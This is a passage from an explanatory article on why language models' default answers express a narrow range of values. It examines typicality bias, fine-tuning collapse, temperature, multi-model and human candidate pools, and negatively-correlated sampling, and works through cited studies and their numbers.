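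Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two options out of four. That concern is fair, but leaving them out also has a drawback. Suppose 100 Americans answer a prompt on the survival dimension, 61 pick the default, and the other 39 split evenly among the remaining answers. Without the default choices, the average score is 0.5. If the default counts as a self-expression answer, the average is $(13 \times 0.5 + 13 + 61)/100 \approx 0.81$. The first figure leaves out the people who preferred the default, and the second gives self-expression an unfair advantage, so the true average is probably somewhere in between.

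When the researchers included the default, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced. The gap between people and models is therefore smaller in the appendix figures, but it remains.

Professional translators produced the non-English answers from English originals, so participants in France or Brazil judged a translation of Llama's English default. Half of the Indian participants read the answers in Hindi and half in English. The English default was less popular in India, but a default that Llama had written in Hindi might have done better or worse.

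### Choosing the dimensions in advance

Zhang and colleagues chose the two dimensions on which the answers differed, so the survey could only find disagreement about those. They acknowledge that participants may also have had other reasons for their choices, such as tone. They say they don't regard the two dimensions as a full account of human values, but argue that preference data should at least be able to capture differences this broad.

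To match prompts to dimensions, they generated answers to each prompt along all four dimensions and kept a dimension that suited the default answer and gave clearly distinct, plausible options. This may have favored dimensions on which Llama's default already leaned one way, which would exaggerate how often defaults lean, at least for Llama and models like it. It wouldn't explain why nearly all the models leaned towards the same two ends, because the procedure did not favor one end over the other.

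On balance, the survey supports a weaker conclusion than its headline. In English, the models' default answers fall fairly consistently on one side of a balanced answer. Those defaults are popular, but 39% to 65% of choices went to other answers. Some of those answers expressed much the same values as the default, so the share of choices that favored different values is smaller, though probably not negligible. A developer who shows raters only default answers will miss those preferences. The same study found that most sets of four sampled answers contained no traditional answer (see the next section).

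### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Raters' preferences may help explain why default answers are narrow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, as decades of psychology experiments suggest. They call this typicality bias. If raters reward the most typical answer, training will make the model write it more often, even when other answers are just as good.

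To formalise this, they take a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as a chatbot, and use the probability it gives an answer as a measure of how typical the answer is. The score that a reward model learns is then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. Training that maximises this score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, has a known best solution, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting the biased score gives

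$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Equally good answers keep their original proportions when there is no bias ($\gamma = 1$), but any bias raises $\gamma$ above 1 and makes common answers more frequent at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a base model gives only two equally good replies to the grief prompt, a secular one 95% of the time and a religious one 5% of the time. If $\gamma = 2$, the religious share falls to $0.05^2/(0.05^2 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.28\%$, and the share of pairs with one reply of each kind would drop from 9.5% to about 0.55%.

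To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average in relative typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points, from roughly four in ten to six in ten.

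They also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, using five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs were not matched for correctness, so typical answers may simply be better. GPT-4 also labelled one of the datasets, and the effect was smallest in OpenAI's summarisation data, which people labelled.

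The matched test is good evidence that the bias exists. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model also tends to give unclear text a low probability, so some of the effect may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The test is less informative about how much narrowing the bias causes. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token scale is 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ would be only about 1.06, and the religious share in the example would fall from 5% to 4.3%. A weaker penalty or shorter answers would make the effect larger, but because the published $\alpha$ is on a different scale from the formula, it doesn't show that the bias explains most of the narrowing.

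Typicality bias also doesn't explain why the defaults lean secular. It amplifies whatever the base model already tends to write, so if a base model mostly wrote religious replies, the bias would make its replies more religious.

### A reward that follows the majority

Training can narrow a model's answers even when raters have no preference for familiar ones. In the earlier example, 30% of raters always picked the religious reply, and a single reward model gave religious replies a weight of about $-0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal solution multiplies the odds of a religious reply by $e^{-0.85/0.1} \approx 0.0002$. A model that started out writing both kinds equally often would end up writing religious replies about 0.02% of the time, though 30% of raters prefer them. Real training stops short of this theoretical optimum but moves towards it, so a modest majority in the labels can produce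 nearly uniform answers.

### Most of the variety can go before preference training

Both explanations concern preference data, but chatbots usually go through supervised fine-tuning first, where they learn to imitate example answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average distance between the answers' embeddings (one minus the cosine similarity).

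The two versions compared went through the same three stages with different data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix of sources. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
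|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety before it saw any preference data and little more afterwards, which is evidence that typicality bias was not the main cause in this case. The bias may still have contributed indirectly, since the models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had already been through their own training. The Instruct model recovered some variety during fine-tuning, probably because its examples came from more sources, and then lost much of it in preference training. Six other versions skipped fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic rewards. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average but were much less accurate.

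Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. Once they removed wrong answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding benchmark, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Answers to questions about values can't be checked this way. Think's variety fell by 78% on prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset focused on contested topics, yet an LLM judge preferred its answers to the base model's more than 80% of the time. The researchers can't tell which perspectives the model lost, because they measured only how far apart the answers were.

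*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also points to instruction tuning. When a prompt called for a uniformly random choice, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favored option led by more than 14 nats, making it over a million times as likely as the alternative. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

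### Fine-tuning can also make models too varied

None of this means that fine-tuning inevitably narrows a model. Skobelev and colleagues show why by breaking down their collision ratio $R$, which is above 1 when a model is less varied than the target population. If $p$ is the population's distribution over answers, $C(p)$ is the chance that two of its answers match, and $b$ is the model's average error for each answer, then

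$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p^\top b}{C(p)}.$$

The variance, which comes from differences between training runs, and the squared error can only raise the ratio. The last term can be negative, which happens when the model underestimates common answers. Suppose 70% of people give a secular answer and 30% a religious one, and ignore the variance. A model that splits 50–50 has a ratio of 0.86, so its answers are too varied, while one that splits 95–5 has a ratio of 1.56.

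Training on enough human answers moved the models towards the human level, but a small amount could move them away from it. On survey questions, the smaller of two Qwen models started close to the human level, and a little fine-tuning made its answers too narrow, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

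Together with the Olmo results, this suggests that how varied a model's answers are depends more on the examples used for fine-tuning than on fine-tuning itself. Training on examples from thousands of people can make a model about as varied as those people, whereas models trained on the output of two other models become narrow.

A model with narrow defaults may still be able to write other kinds of answers. Llama wrote the traditional and survival answers in the five-country survey once the researchers named the values they wanted.

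## Drawing candidates independently: higher temperature, more models, human writers

A developer who doesn't know which values to ask for can draw each candidate independently and hope that the answers differ by chance. The usual ways to make the draws more varied are to raise the temperature, sample from more models, and include answers written by people.

### What temperature does to a single word

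A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between logits, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled.

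Suppose one word determines whether a sentence in the reply to the grieving user, and so the reply itself, is secular or religious, and the religious word's logit is 4 lower than the secular word's. The religious word's probability is $1/(1+e^4) \approx 1.8\%$ at temperature 1. Temperature 2 halves the effective gap to 2, which raises the probability to $1/(1+e^2) \approx 11.9\%$. The chance of at least one religious reply in a set of four rises from 7% to 40%, so raising the temperature looks like an easy solution.

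But the sampler applies the same temperature to every other word. Suppose the reply has 100 other positions, each with one right token and one wrong token whose logit is 7 lower. The chance of at least one mistake is about 9% at temperature 1 and 95% at temperature 2. Real vocabularies make this worse, because they contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. If 10,000 of them each have a logit 14 below the right token's, their combined probability is 0.8% at temperature 1 and 90% at temperature 2.

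Developers therefore often combine temperature with a filter such as min-p or top-p. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%, and discards the rest. This removes nonsense, but it can also remove rare opinions. In the two-word example at temperature 1, the secular word has a probability of 98.2%, so top-p at 90% keeps only that word and the religious reply becomes impossible.

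### More varied words, much the same values

Even when the text stays coherent, a higher temperature can vary the wording of replies without varying the values they express. Suppose there are twenty secular openings with equal logits and one religious opening with a logit 4 lower. The religious opening has a probability of 0.09% at temperature 1 and 0.67% at temperature 2, and no temperature can raise it above one in 21, or 4.8%. Raising the temperature can even make religious replies rarer. If the religious opening's logit were instead 2 higher than each secular one's, its probability would fall from 27% at temperature 1 to 12% at temperature 2.

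Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four answers includes each end of their two value dimensions. At temperature 1, averaged over the 21 models they tested, 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. The chance of a traditional answer probably differs between prompts, which affects how much extra draws would help. If the chance were the same for every prompt, it would be about 4% per draw, and a developer would need about 17 draws for an even chance of getting a traditional answer. If 15% of prompts always drew a traditional answer and the others never did, extra draws would not help.

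The judge that classified these answers had mislabelled up to a fifth of the survey answers on the traditional dimension. It can't have mistaken secular answers for traditional ones that often here, because independent mistakes at that rate would have produced 59% coverage even if the models had written no traditional answers. It may have missed some traditional answers, in which case true coverage is higher than 15%.

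Zhang and colleagues also report that coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. The main text lists the other temperatures they tried as 0 and 0.5, but an appendix lists 0 and 0.1. They tried nothing above 1, so the finding applies to ordinary settings.

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tried higher temperatures. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of 60,000 prompts four times, used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the four, and trained Llama on the resulting pairs with DPO. They tested it on eight standard benchmarks and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates are adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

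| Sampling temperature | Average reward of the answers | AlpacaEval win rate after training | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.44 | 26.9% | 60.2 |
| 2 | −10.56 | 26.8% | 59.4 |
| 3 | −10.77 | 26.2% | 58.8 |
| No training | n/a | 24.4% | 60.9 |

The samples drawn at higher temperature were worse, judging by the reward model's scores and Li and Khashabi's reading. Training on them gave slightly worse results, though the differences in win rate are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment measured only quality, so some of these samples may have expressed unusual values that the reward model scored low.

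### Pools with many models

Developers can also draw each candidate from a different model. The best-known example is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, 12 commercial and nine open. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, many of them about values or controversial topics, and up to four models replied. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Participants rated each reply on a slider, and the highest-rated model then supplied two replies in every later turn.

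This design allows a rough comparison between adding models and sampling one model repeatedly. Kirk and colleagues found that two replies from the same model were more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and that participants rated them more similarly. The ratings may be closer partly because participants had already chosen that model as their favorite. Only 8,011 of PRISM's 27,172 rated sets contained replies from several models, so most of the dataset is less varied than its 21 models suggest.

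Drawing from more models makes the values in a set of replies more diverse only if some of the models favor different values. If four models each write a religious reply to the grief prompt 5% of the time, taking one reply from each gives a set with both religious and non-religious replies 18.5% of the time, the same as four draws from one such model. If one of the four instead writes religious replies 60% of the time, the chance of getting both kinds rises to 66%. But if that model is the only exception in a pool of 21, a random choice of four models includes it 19% of the time, and the overall chance of getting both kinds is 28%.

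Such exceptions appear to be uncommon, at least in English. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested leaned towards the same two ends, and that one suitably prompted model served their purpose better than PRISM's 21 models (see the next section). Models from different companies learn from overlapping web text, go through similar training, and sometimes learn from each other's output, as Olmo 3 did. The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind is about how similar this makes their ideas, but a shared lean in values is enough to limit what a larger pool of models can add.

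Changing the language might add more variety than changing the model. Some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi, so Zhang and colleagues suggest generating answers in another language and translating them back, though they haven't tested this.

A mixed pool reliably adds a range of quality and style. UltraFeedback, an early dataset of this kind that many later experiments reuse, has answers from models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 labelled them. (The discussion of which pairs to label covers a later version with a pool of 30 models.) When one model is much stronger than the other, the labels mostly record that people, or GPT-4, prefer competent answers.

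Experiments suggest that developers don't need much difference in quality between candidates. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, used answers from 17 open models and had another model score them from 0 to 9. Training worked best on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points. Pairs with a gap of 4 or more did 5.4 points worse on average, while pairs with a gap of 1 did only 1.3 points worse. Li and Khashabi similarly got better results when they kept the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward and mixed them with Llama's own answers. But their filter, like any based on a reward model, could also remove religious replies.

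### Answers the trained model would never write

Candidates are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy otherwise. Suppose the model being trained tells every bereaved user to keep a diary, and no other model does. Labels on the other models' answers contain no evidence about that advice, so training on them does not directly discourage it.

DPO makes this problem particularly clear. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, gives an example with three possible answers. If the data contain only a preference for the first over the second, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by never writing the second. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability between the first answer and the third, which nobody rated. The older method, which uses a separate reward model, is less prone to this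 problem because the reward model scores new answers from the chatbot during training, though its scores are still guesses for kinds of answers missing from the labelled data.

DPO also has trouble making a very unlikely answer common. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images, argues that the training signal vanishes when the reference model almost never writes the preferred answer. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the winning and losing answers' implicit scores, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. According to the paper, $\hat r_w$ goes to infinity as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ approaches zero, so the weight goes to zero. That isn't true at the start of training, when the trained and reference models are identical. The ratio is then 1 and the weight is 0.5, however unlikely the answer is.

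A weaker version of the argument holds. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a trillion, and training raises this to one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change to the losing answer, $\hat r_w$ is 1.38 and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. The training signal is now less than half as strong as it was at the start, even though the model still almost never writes the preferred answer.

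Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how many labels each approach needs. They measure the mismatch between the model that writes the candidates and the ideal model that training aims at. With a single feature, the mismatch $C$ is the feature's variance in the ideal model's answers divided by its variance in the candidates. If the ideal model would write religious replies 30% of the time and the current one does so 5% of the time,

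$$C = \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.4.$$

In the worst case, a learner trained only on answers from the starting model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. A learner that draws a new batch from the updated model after each round needs on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, these are $10{,}000C$ and about $4.6C$. The second learner needs fewer labels because each round brings the model closer to the ideal, which reduces the mismatch in the next batch.

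The result assumes that the first batch is large enough to contain some useful comparisons, and that a single score describes everyone's preferences. The second assumption matters more here because a single score follows the majority. The ideal model may therefore write almost no religious replies, and each round of on-policy sampling would then offer fewer chances to learn what the minority wants. Kim and colleagues also show that a first batch designed in advance to spread across the features, followed by one ordinary round, is enough for convergence, so a fixed set of candidates isn't bad in itself.

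Most of the remedies that Song surveys for off-policy data weight each answer by how likely the current model is to write it, relative to how often it occurs in the data. This makes training steadier but can undo an attempt to diversify the candidates. Suppose half the candidates are religious replies from another model and half are secular, while the model in training writes religious replies 5% of the time. Each religious reply gets a weight of $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ and each secular one a weight of $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$, which restores the original imbalance.

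These problems affect the step that trains the chatbot. A rater's label on a religious reply is evidence of what the rater likes, no matter who wrote the reply, so a developer can fit a reward model on off-policy candidates and then train the chatbot on its own answers, scored by that reward model.

### On-policy, off-policy and mixed data compared

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran up to two rounds of DPO on three small models. In each round they trained the model on either UltraFeedback's answers or its own, and used the same preference model, PairRM, to label both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

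| Model | No training | One off-policy round | One on-policy round | Off-policy, then on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from UltraFeedback's. Phi-2 got slightly worse in both cases. Zephyr did benefit from its own answers after a round of training on other models' answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse candidates in an early stage of training and good ones in a later stage. Another possible explanation is that Zephyr started far below some of the models in UltraFeedback's pool and improved by imitating better answers, whether or not they were diverse.

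Li and Khashabi found that the best source depends on the task. They kept the training algorithm and the reward model that labelled the answers the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better when trained on its own answers for mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), and better with UltraFeedback's answers for creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). People's tastes differ most on the last two tasks, which suggests that UltraFeedback's answers may help more where tastes vary. But the gaps are small, and each covers only part of one benchmark. A single reward model also supplied all the labels, so the gains can't come from learning that different people want different things.

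A half-and-half mixture did better overall than either source alone. The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval, matches the results for one of its two models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The same calculation for Llama gives about 3.0 points. *AIR* reports a smaller benefit on six benchmarks, where pairs with one on-policy and one off-policy answer beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.4 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.6.

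How the developer mixes the sources matters more than these averages suggest. In a further test, *AIR* kept the half-and-half mixture but always took the preferred response from the same source.

| Which answer wins | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Either source | 29.4 |
| Always the model's own | 23.4 |
| Always another model's | 15.9 |

The untrained model averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks, so training on pairs in which another model always won was worse than no training. The model probably learned to recognise the source of an answer instead of the qualities that made it good. Some developers build such datasets deliberately. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of preference pairs, lists datasets in which the stronger model's answer automatically wins as one of the commonly used types.

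The same confusion can affect values. If every religious reply in a pool comes from one model and every secular reply from another, developers can't tell from the labels whether annotators prefer religion or the first model's style. A developer who adds a model for its different values should also collect some ordinary answers from it.

### Answers written by people

People can supply answers that models don't produce. The human answers that Davey and colleagues studied were more varied than those of different models, and a person with an uncommon view can state it directly, without relying on a model to express it by chance. In the pilot for their survey, Zhang and colleagues used Remesh, a platform on which participants write free-form answers and vote on each other's, so each person's answer becomes a candidate for everyone else.

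Raters can also edit a model's answer. If someone adds a line about prayer to a secular reply, the two versions share most of their text, so a preference between them is easier to attribute to that line than if a person and a model had written separate answers. But the editor naturally prefers the edited version, so the developer has to show both versions to other raters to learn how common that preference is.

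Websites offer human answers on a much larger scale. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, built 12,149 sets of about four options from Reddit comments in 6,919 communities. They used only posts with at least ten comments, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the rest by maximal marginal relevance. This method repeatedly picks the comment that is closest to the post and furthest from those already picked. In its usual form, the score of a comment $c$ is

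$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(c, q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\text{sim}(c, s),$$

where $q$ is the post, $S$ is the set picked so far, sim is the similarity between embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the set for a post about grief already has a comment that recommends a counsellor. A second comment about therapy, with a similarity of 0.7 to the post and 0.75 to the first comment, scores $-0.025$. A comment about prayer, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, scores 0.1 and goes in.

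Lin and Wei then filled each set with comments of low, middling and high popularity and of different emotional tone. They rejected any comment with a similarity of 0.8 or more to one already in the set. Finally, they discarded sets that did not span several levels of popularity and tone, and sets with identical vote scores.

Including unpopular comments is a strength, since a list of only the top comments would repeat the majority's view. But the rule selects for differences in wording, topic and mood, and only incidentally for differences in values. An angry comment and a cheerful one can share the same outlook. The rule could even exclude the most informative comparisons. In the friend-or-prayer set from earlier, replies that differed only in their advice had a similarity of 0.85, so a cutoff of 0.8 would never allow both in the same set.

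The votes are harder to interpret than raters' choices. Reddit shows only upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment with 10 up and 5 down has the same score as one with 100 up and 95 down, although 67% of voters upvoted the first and 51% the second. Lin and Wei estimate the missing counts using the upvote share of the whole post. Such estimates can't correct for who saw each comment. Early comments have longer to collect votes, and voters never had to choose among the four options that later formed the set.

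Lin and Wei tested 17 models, all much weaker than the best current ones, on predicting which option a community liked best. The most accurate, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and models did worse on small communities than on popular ones. The comments may therefore reflect preferences the models haven't learned, particularly in small communities, but errors in the estimated votes would also lower the scores.

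Mixing human answers with model answers brings back the problem of sources. Human answers tend to be shorter and less polished, and in *AIR*'s experiment, training was ruined when winners and losers consistently came from different sources. A developer can avoid this by comparing human answers only with each other, as CommunityBench does. It is also getting harder to be sure that a person wrote a given answer. Schaeffer and colleagues gave up collecting human answers for that reason, and CommunityBench's comments run to September 2025, long after chatbots became common.

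## Asking one model for several different answers at once

When a developer samples four answers independently, no answer affects the others. If a model usually tells the grieving user that time heals, it may well write that four times. The developer can instead ask for four different answers in a single request. The model then writes them one after another in the same text, so each answer can depend on the ones before it.

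### Negatively-correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach and call it negatively-correlated sampling. Once a set contains one kind of answer, a second answer of that kind becomes less likely. Let $I_i$ be 1 if candidate $i$ is religious and 0 otherwise. For two candidates $i$ and $j$ in the same set, negative correlation means that

$$P(I_j = 1 \mid I_i = 1) < P(I_j = 1).$$

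With independent sampling, the two sides are equal.

The prompt is short. It begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and then tells the model to start each response with a marker so that software can separate them. It doesn't mention religion, tradition or any other particular value.

For example, GPT-4o received the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent answers all began with "Of course!" and were nearly interchangeable. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one described chatting as a break the user might need, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested starting it for five minutes, and one said that life isn't all about productivity. A rater could use this set to record a preference for rest over work, or the reverse.

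Zhang and colleagues mention a way to get negative correlation without relying on a prompt: determinantal point processes, probability models that make a set less likely the more alike its members are. In the simplest version, a pair with similarity $s$ has weight $1 - s^2$. A developer could use this to choose candidates from a large pool, but the choices would reflect any flaws in the similarity measure. In the sets compared earlier, two secular replies with different advice had a cosine similarity of 0.70, while a reply about friends and one about prayer had 0.85. The weights are 0.51 and 0.28, so the method would favor the secular pair.

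### Making rare answers commoner, or spreading them out

Asking for diverse values can raise coverage by making rare kinds of answers more common and by spreading them more evenly across the candidate sets.

Suppose 25% of all candidate replies are religious. If the four replies in each set are drawn independently, about 68% of sets ($1 - 0.75^4$) contain at least one religious reply, including 26% that contain two or more. The other 32% contain none. If every set instead contained exactly one, coverage would rise to 100%, although religious replies would still make up 25% of all candidates.

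With the short prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that average coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. Coverage figures alone don't show which effect was responsible. Here are two ways to get from 15% to 60%:

- Traditional answers become commoner. They make up 4% of candidates at first and 20.5% afterwards, and the draws are still independent, so coverage goes from $1 - 0.96^4 \approx 15\%$ to $1 - 0.795^4 \approx 60\%$.
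- Traditional answers spread out. They make up 15% of candidates throughout. At first, 15 prompts in every 100 get four traditional answers and the rest get none. Afterwards, 60 prompts get one each.

However, the second route also makes traditional answers more common on 45 of the prompts, where the model previously never wrote them. If the share of such answers on a prompt stays fixed at $p$, spreading can raise that prompt's coverage from $1-(1-p)^4$ to at most $4p$, or 100% if $p$ is above a quarter. The largest proportional gain is a factor of 1.46, at $p = 25\%$, where coverage rises from 68% to 100%. Spreading within prompts could therefore have raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to no more than 22%, and of survival values from 30% to no more than 44%. The reported figures are higher, so the prompt must also have made these answers more common on many prompts where they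 had been rare or absent.

The two routes are about equally good for learning what people want. If the developer picks two candidates at random from a set, the chance that exactly one is traditional is about 33% with the first route and 30% with the second. But if the main benefit comes from making rare answers more common, a developer might get much of it by sampling answers independently with a prompt that asks for less common values. Zhang and colleagues did not include that comparison in their learning experiment.

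The 60% figure also doesn't measure how traditional the answers were. The judge recorded only which side of the balanced answer each one fell on, so a set of four mild answers could count as covering both ends.

### An experiment with three versions of one dataset

Better coverage is only useful if a model can learn more from the resulting choices. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three versions of the dataset:

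- answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently at temperature 1;
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models;
- answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together, in response to the request for diverse values.

A GPT-4o judge replaced the raters. In each run, it applied one fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. It compared every pair of answers in a set in both orders and recorded a tie if the two results conflicted. It could also record a tie when the value dimension was irrelevant to the prompt or both answers expressed it equally. Each answer got 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and the answer with the most points became the chosen one.

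In a set with one traditional answer and three equally secular ones, the traditional answer gets 3 points and the others get 1 each. If all four are equally secular, each gets 1.5 points and the choice is arbitrary, so sets without variety give the learner random labels.

The researchers then tried to teach the judge's preference to two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, in four ways. Prompt steering involved no training and put ten prompts from the training set, with their chosen answers, into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. DPO started from the fine-tuned model and trained it on three pairs per prompt, each containing the chosen answer and one of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, also started from the fine-tuned model. The model wrote four new answers to a prompt,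 and each was scored by having the judge compare it with a random candidate from the dataset. GRPO then reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the four.

Finally, the same judge compared the adapted model's answers to the test prompts with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means adaptation did not, on net, move the answers towards the intended value. The table gives the win rates in percent, with the 8B model first and the 70B model second.

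| Value and method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational: prompt steering | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.2 / 50.4 | 53.8 / 56.2 |
| Secular-rational: SFT | 51.3 / 49.7 | 49.9 / 50.6 | 57.0 / 55.3 |
| Secular-rational: DPO | 52.8 / 51.0 | 52.7 / 51.9 | 70.1 / 64.0 |
| Secular-rational: GRPO | 51.9 / 48.6 | 49.9 / 50.0 | 64.4 / 54.6 |
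| Traditional: prompt steering | 49.0 / 50.5 | 51.1 / 51.6 | 52.5 / 58.5 |
| Traditional: SFT | 49.5 / 50.2 | 56.3 / 54.1 | 69.6 / 70.8 |
| Traditional: DPO | 48.9 / 49.8 | 56.3 / 52.9 | 81.2 / 81.6 |
| Traditional: GRPO | 51.2 / 61.6 | 58.3 / 58.9 | 82.7 / 79.4 |
| Self-expression: prompt steering | 60.9 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.2 | 77.0 / 86.2 |
| Self-expression: SFT | 56.8 / 51.2 | 52.3 / 53.6 | 77.1 / 70.3 |
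| Self-expression: DPO | 67.6 / 59.0 | 63.2 / 61.5 | 95.8 / 87.1 |
| Self-expression: GRPO | 57.0 / 43.3 | 53.8 / 50.1 | 87.7 / 63.7 |
| Survival: prompt steering | 40.1 / 43.3 | 49.4 / 52.3 | 42.8 / 53.0 |
| Survival: SFT | 46.9 / 52.2 | 61.4 / 60.0 | 73.9 / 78.4 |
| Survival: DPO | 50.9 / 58.1 | 61.6 / 60.0 | 80.8 / 85.2 |
| Survival: GRPO | 49.2 / 57.3 | 65.0 / 62.2 | 79.6 / 88.4 |

Across the three training methods (excluding prompt steering), the average win rate was 53% with one model's independent answers, 56% with 21 models' answers, and 75% with answers written together. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%, which fits most of the table, but the secular-rational results are lower, at 55–70%, and some results with independent answers are well above chance, at up to 67.6%. They also say the improvement holds across all methods and values.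 This is true relative to one model's independent answers, but for prompt steering towards survival values, the 8B model did better with the 21 models' answers (49.4%) than with answers written together (42.8%).

The middle column suggests that adding models helped a little. For the two values that default answers seldom express, training on 21 models' answers gave average win rates of 56% (traditional) and 62% (survival), compared with about 52% for each with one model. For the other two values, adding models made no difference on average. We would expect this pattern if a few of the 21 models sometimes gave traditional or survival-oriented answers. But PRISM's answers were also shorter and came from older models, so the columns differ in more than the number of models.

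More varied candidates helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favored. If all four candidates lean the same way by about the same amount, choosing among them provides no signal for training the model to lean further. If the set includes a traditional answer, training can move the model away from it.

### How many of the comparisons were ties?

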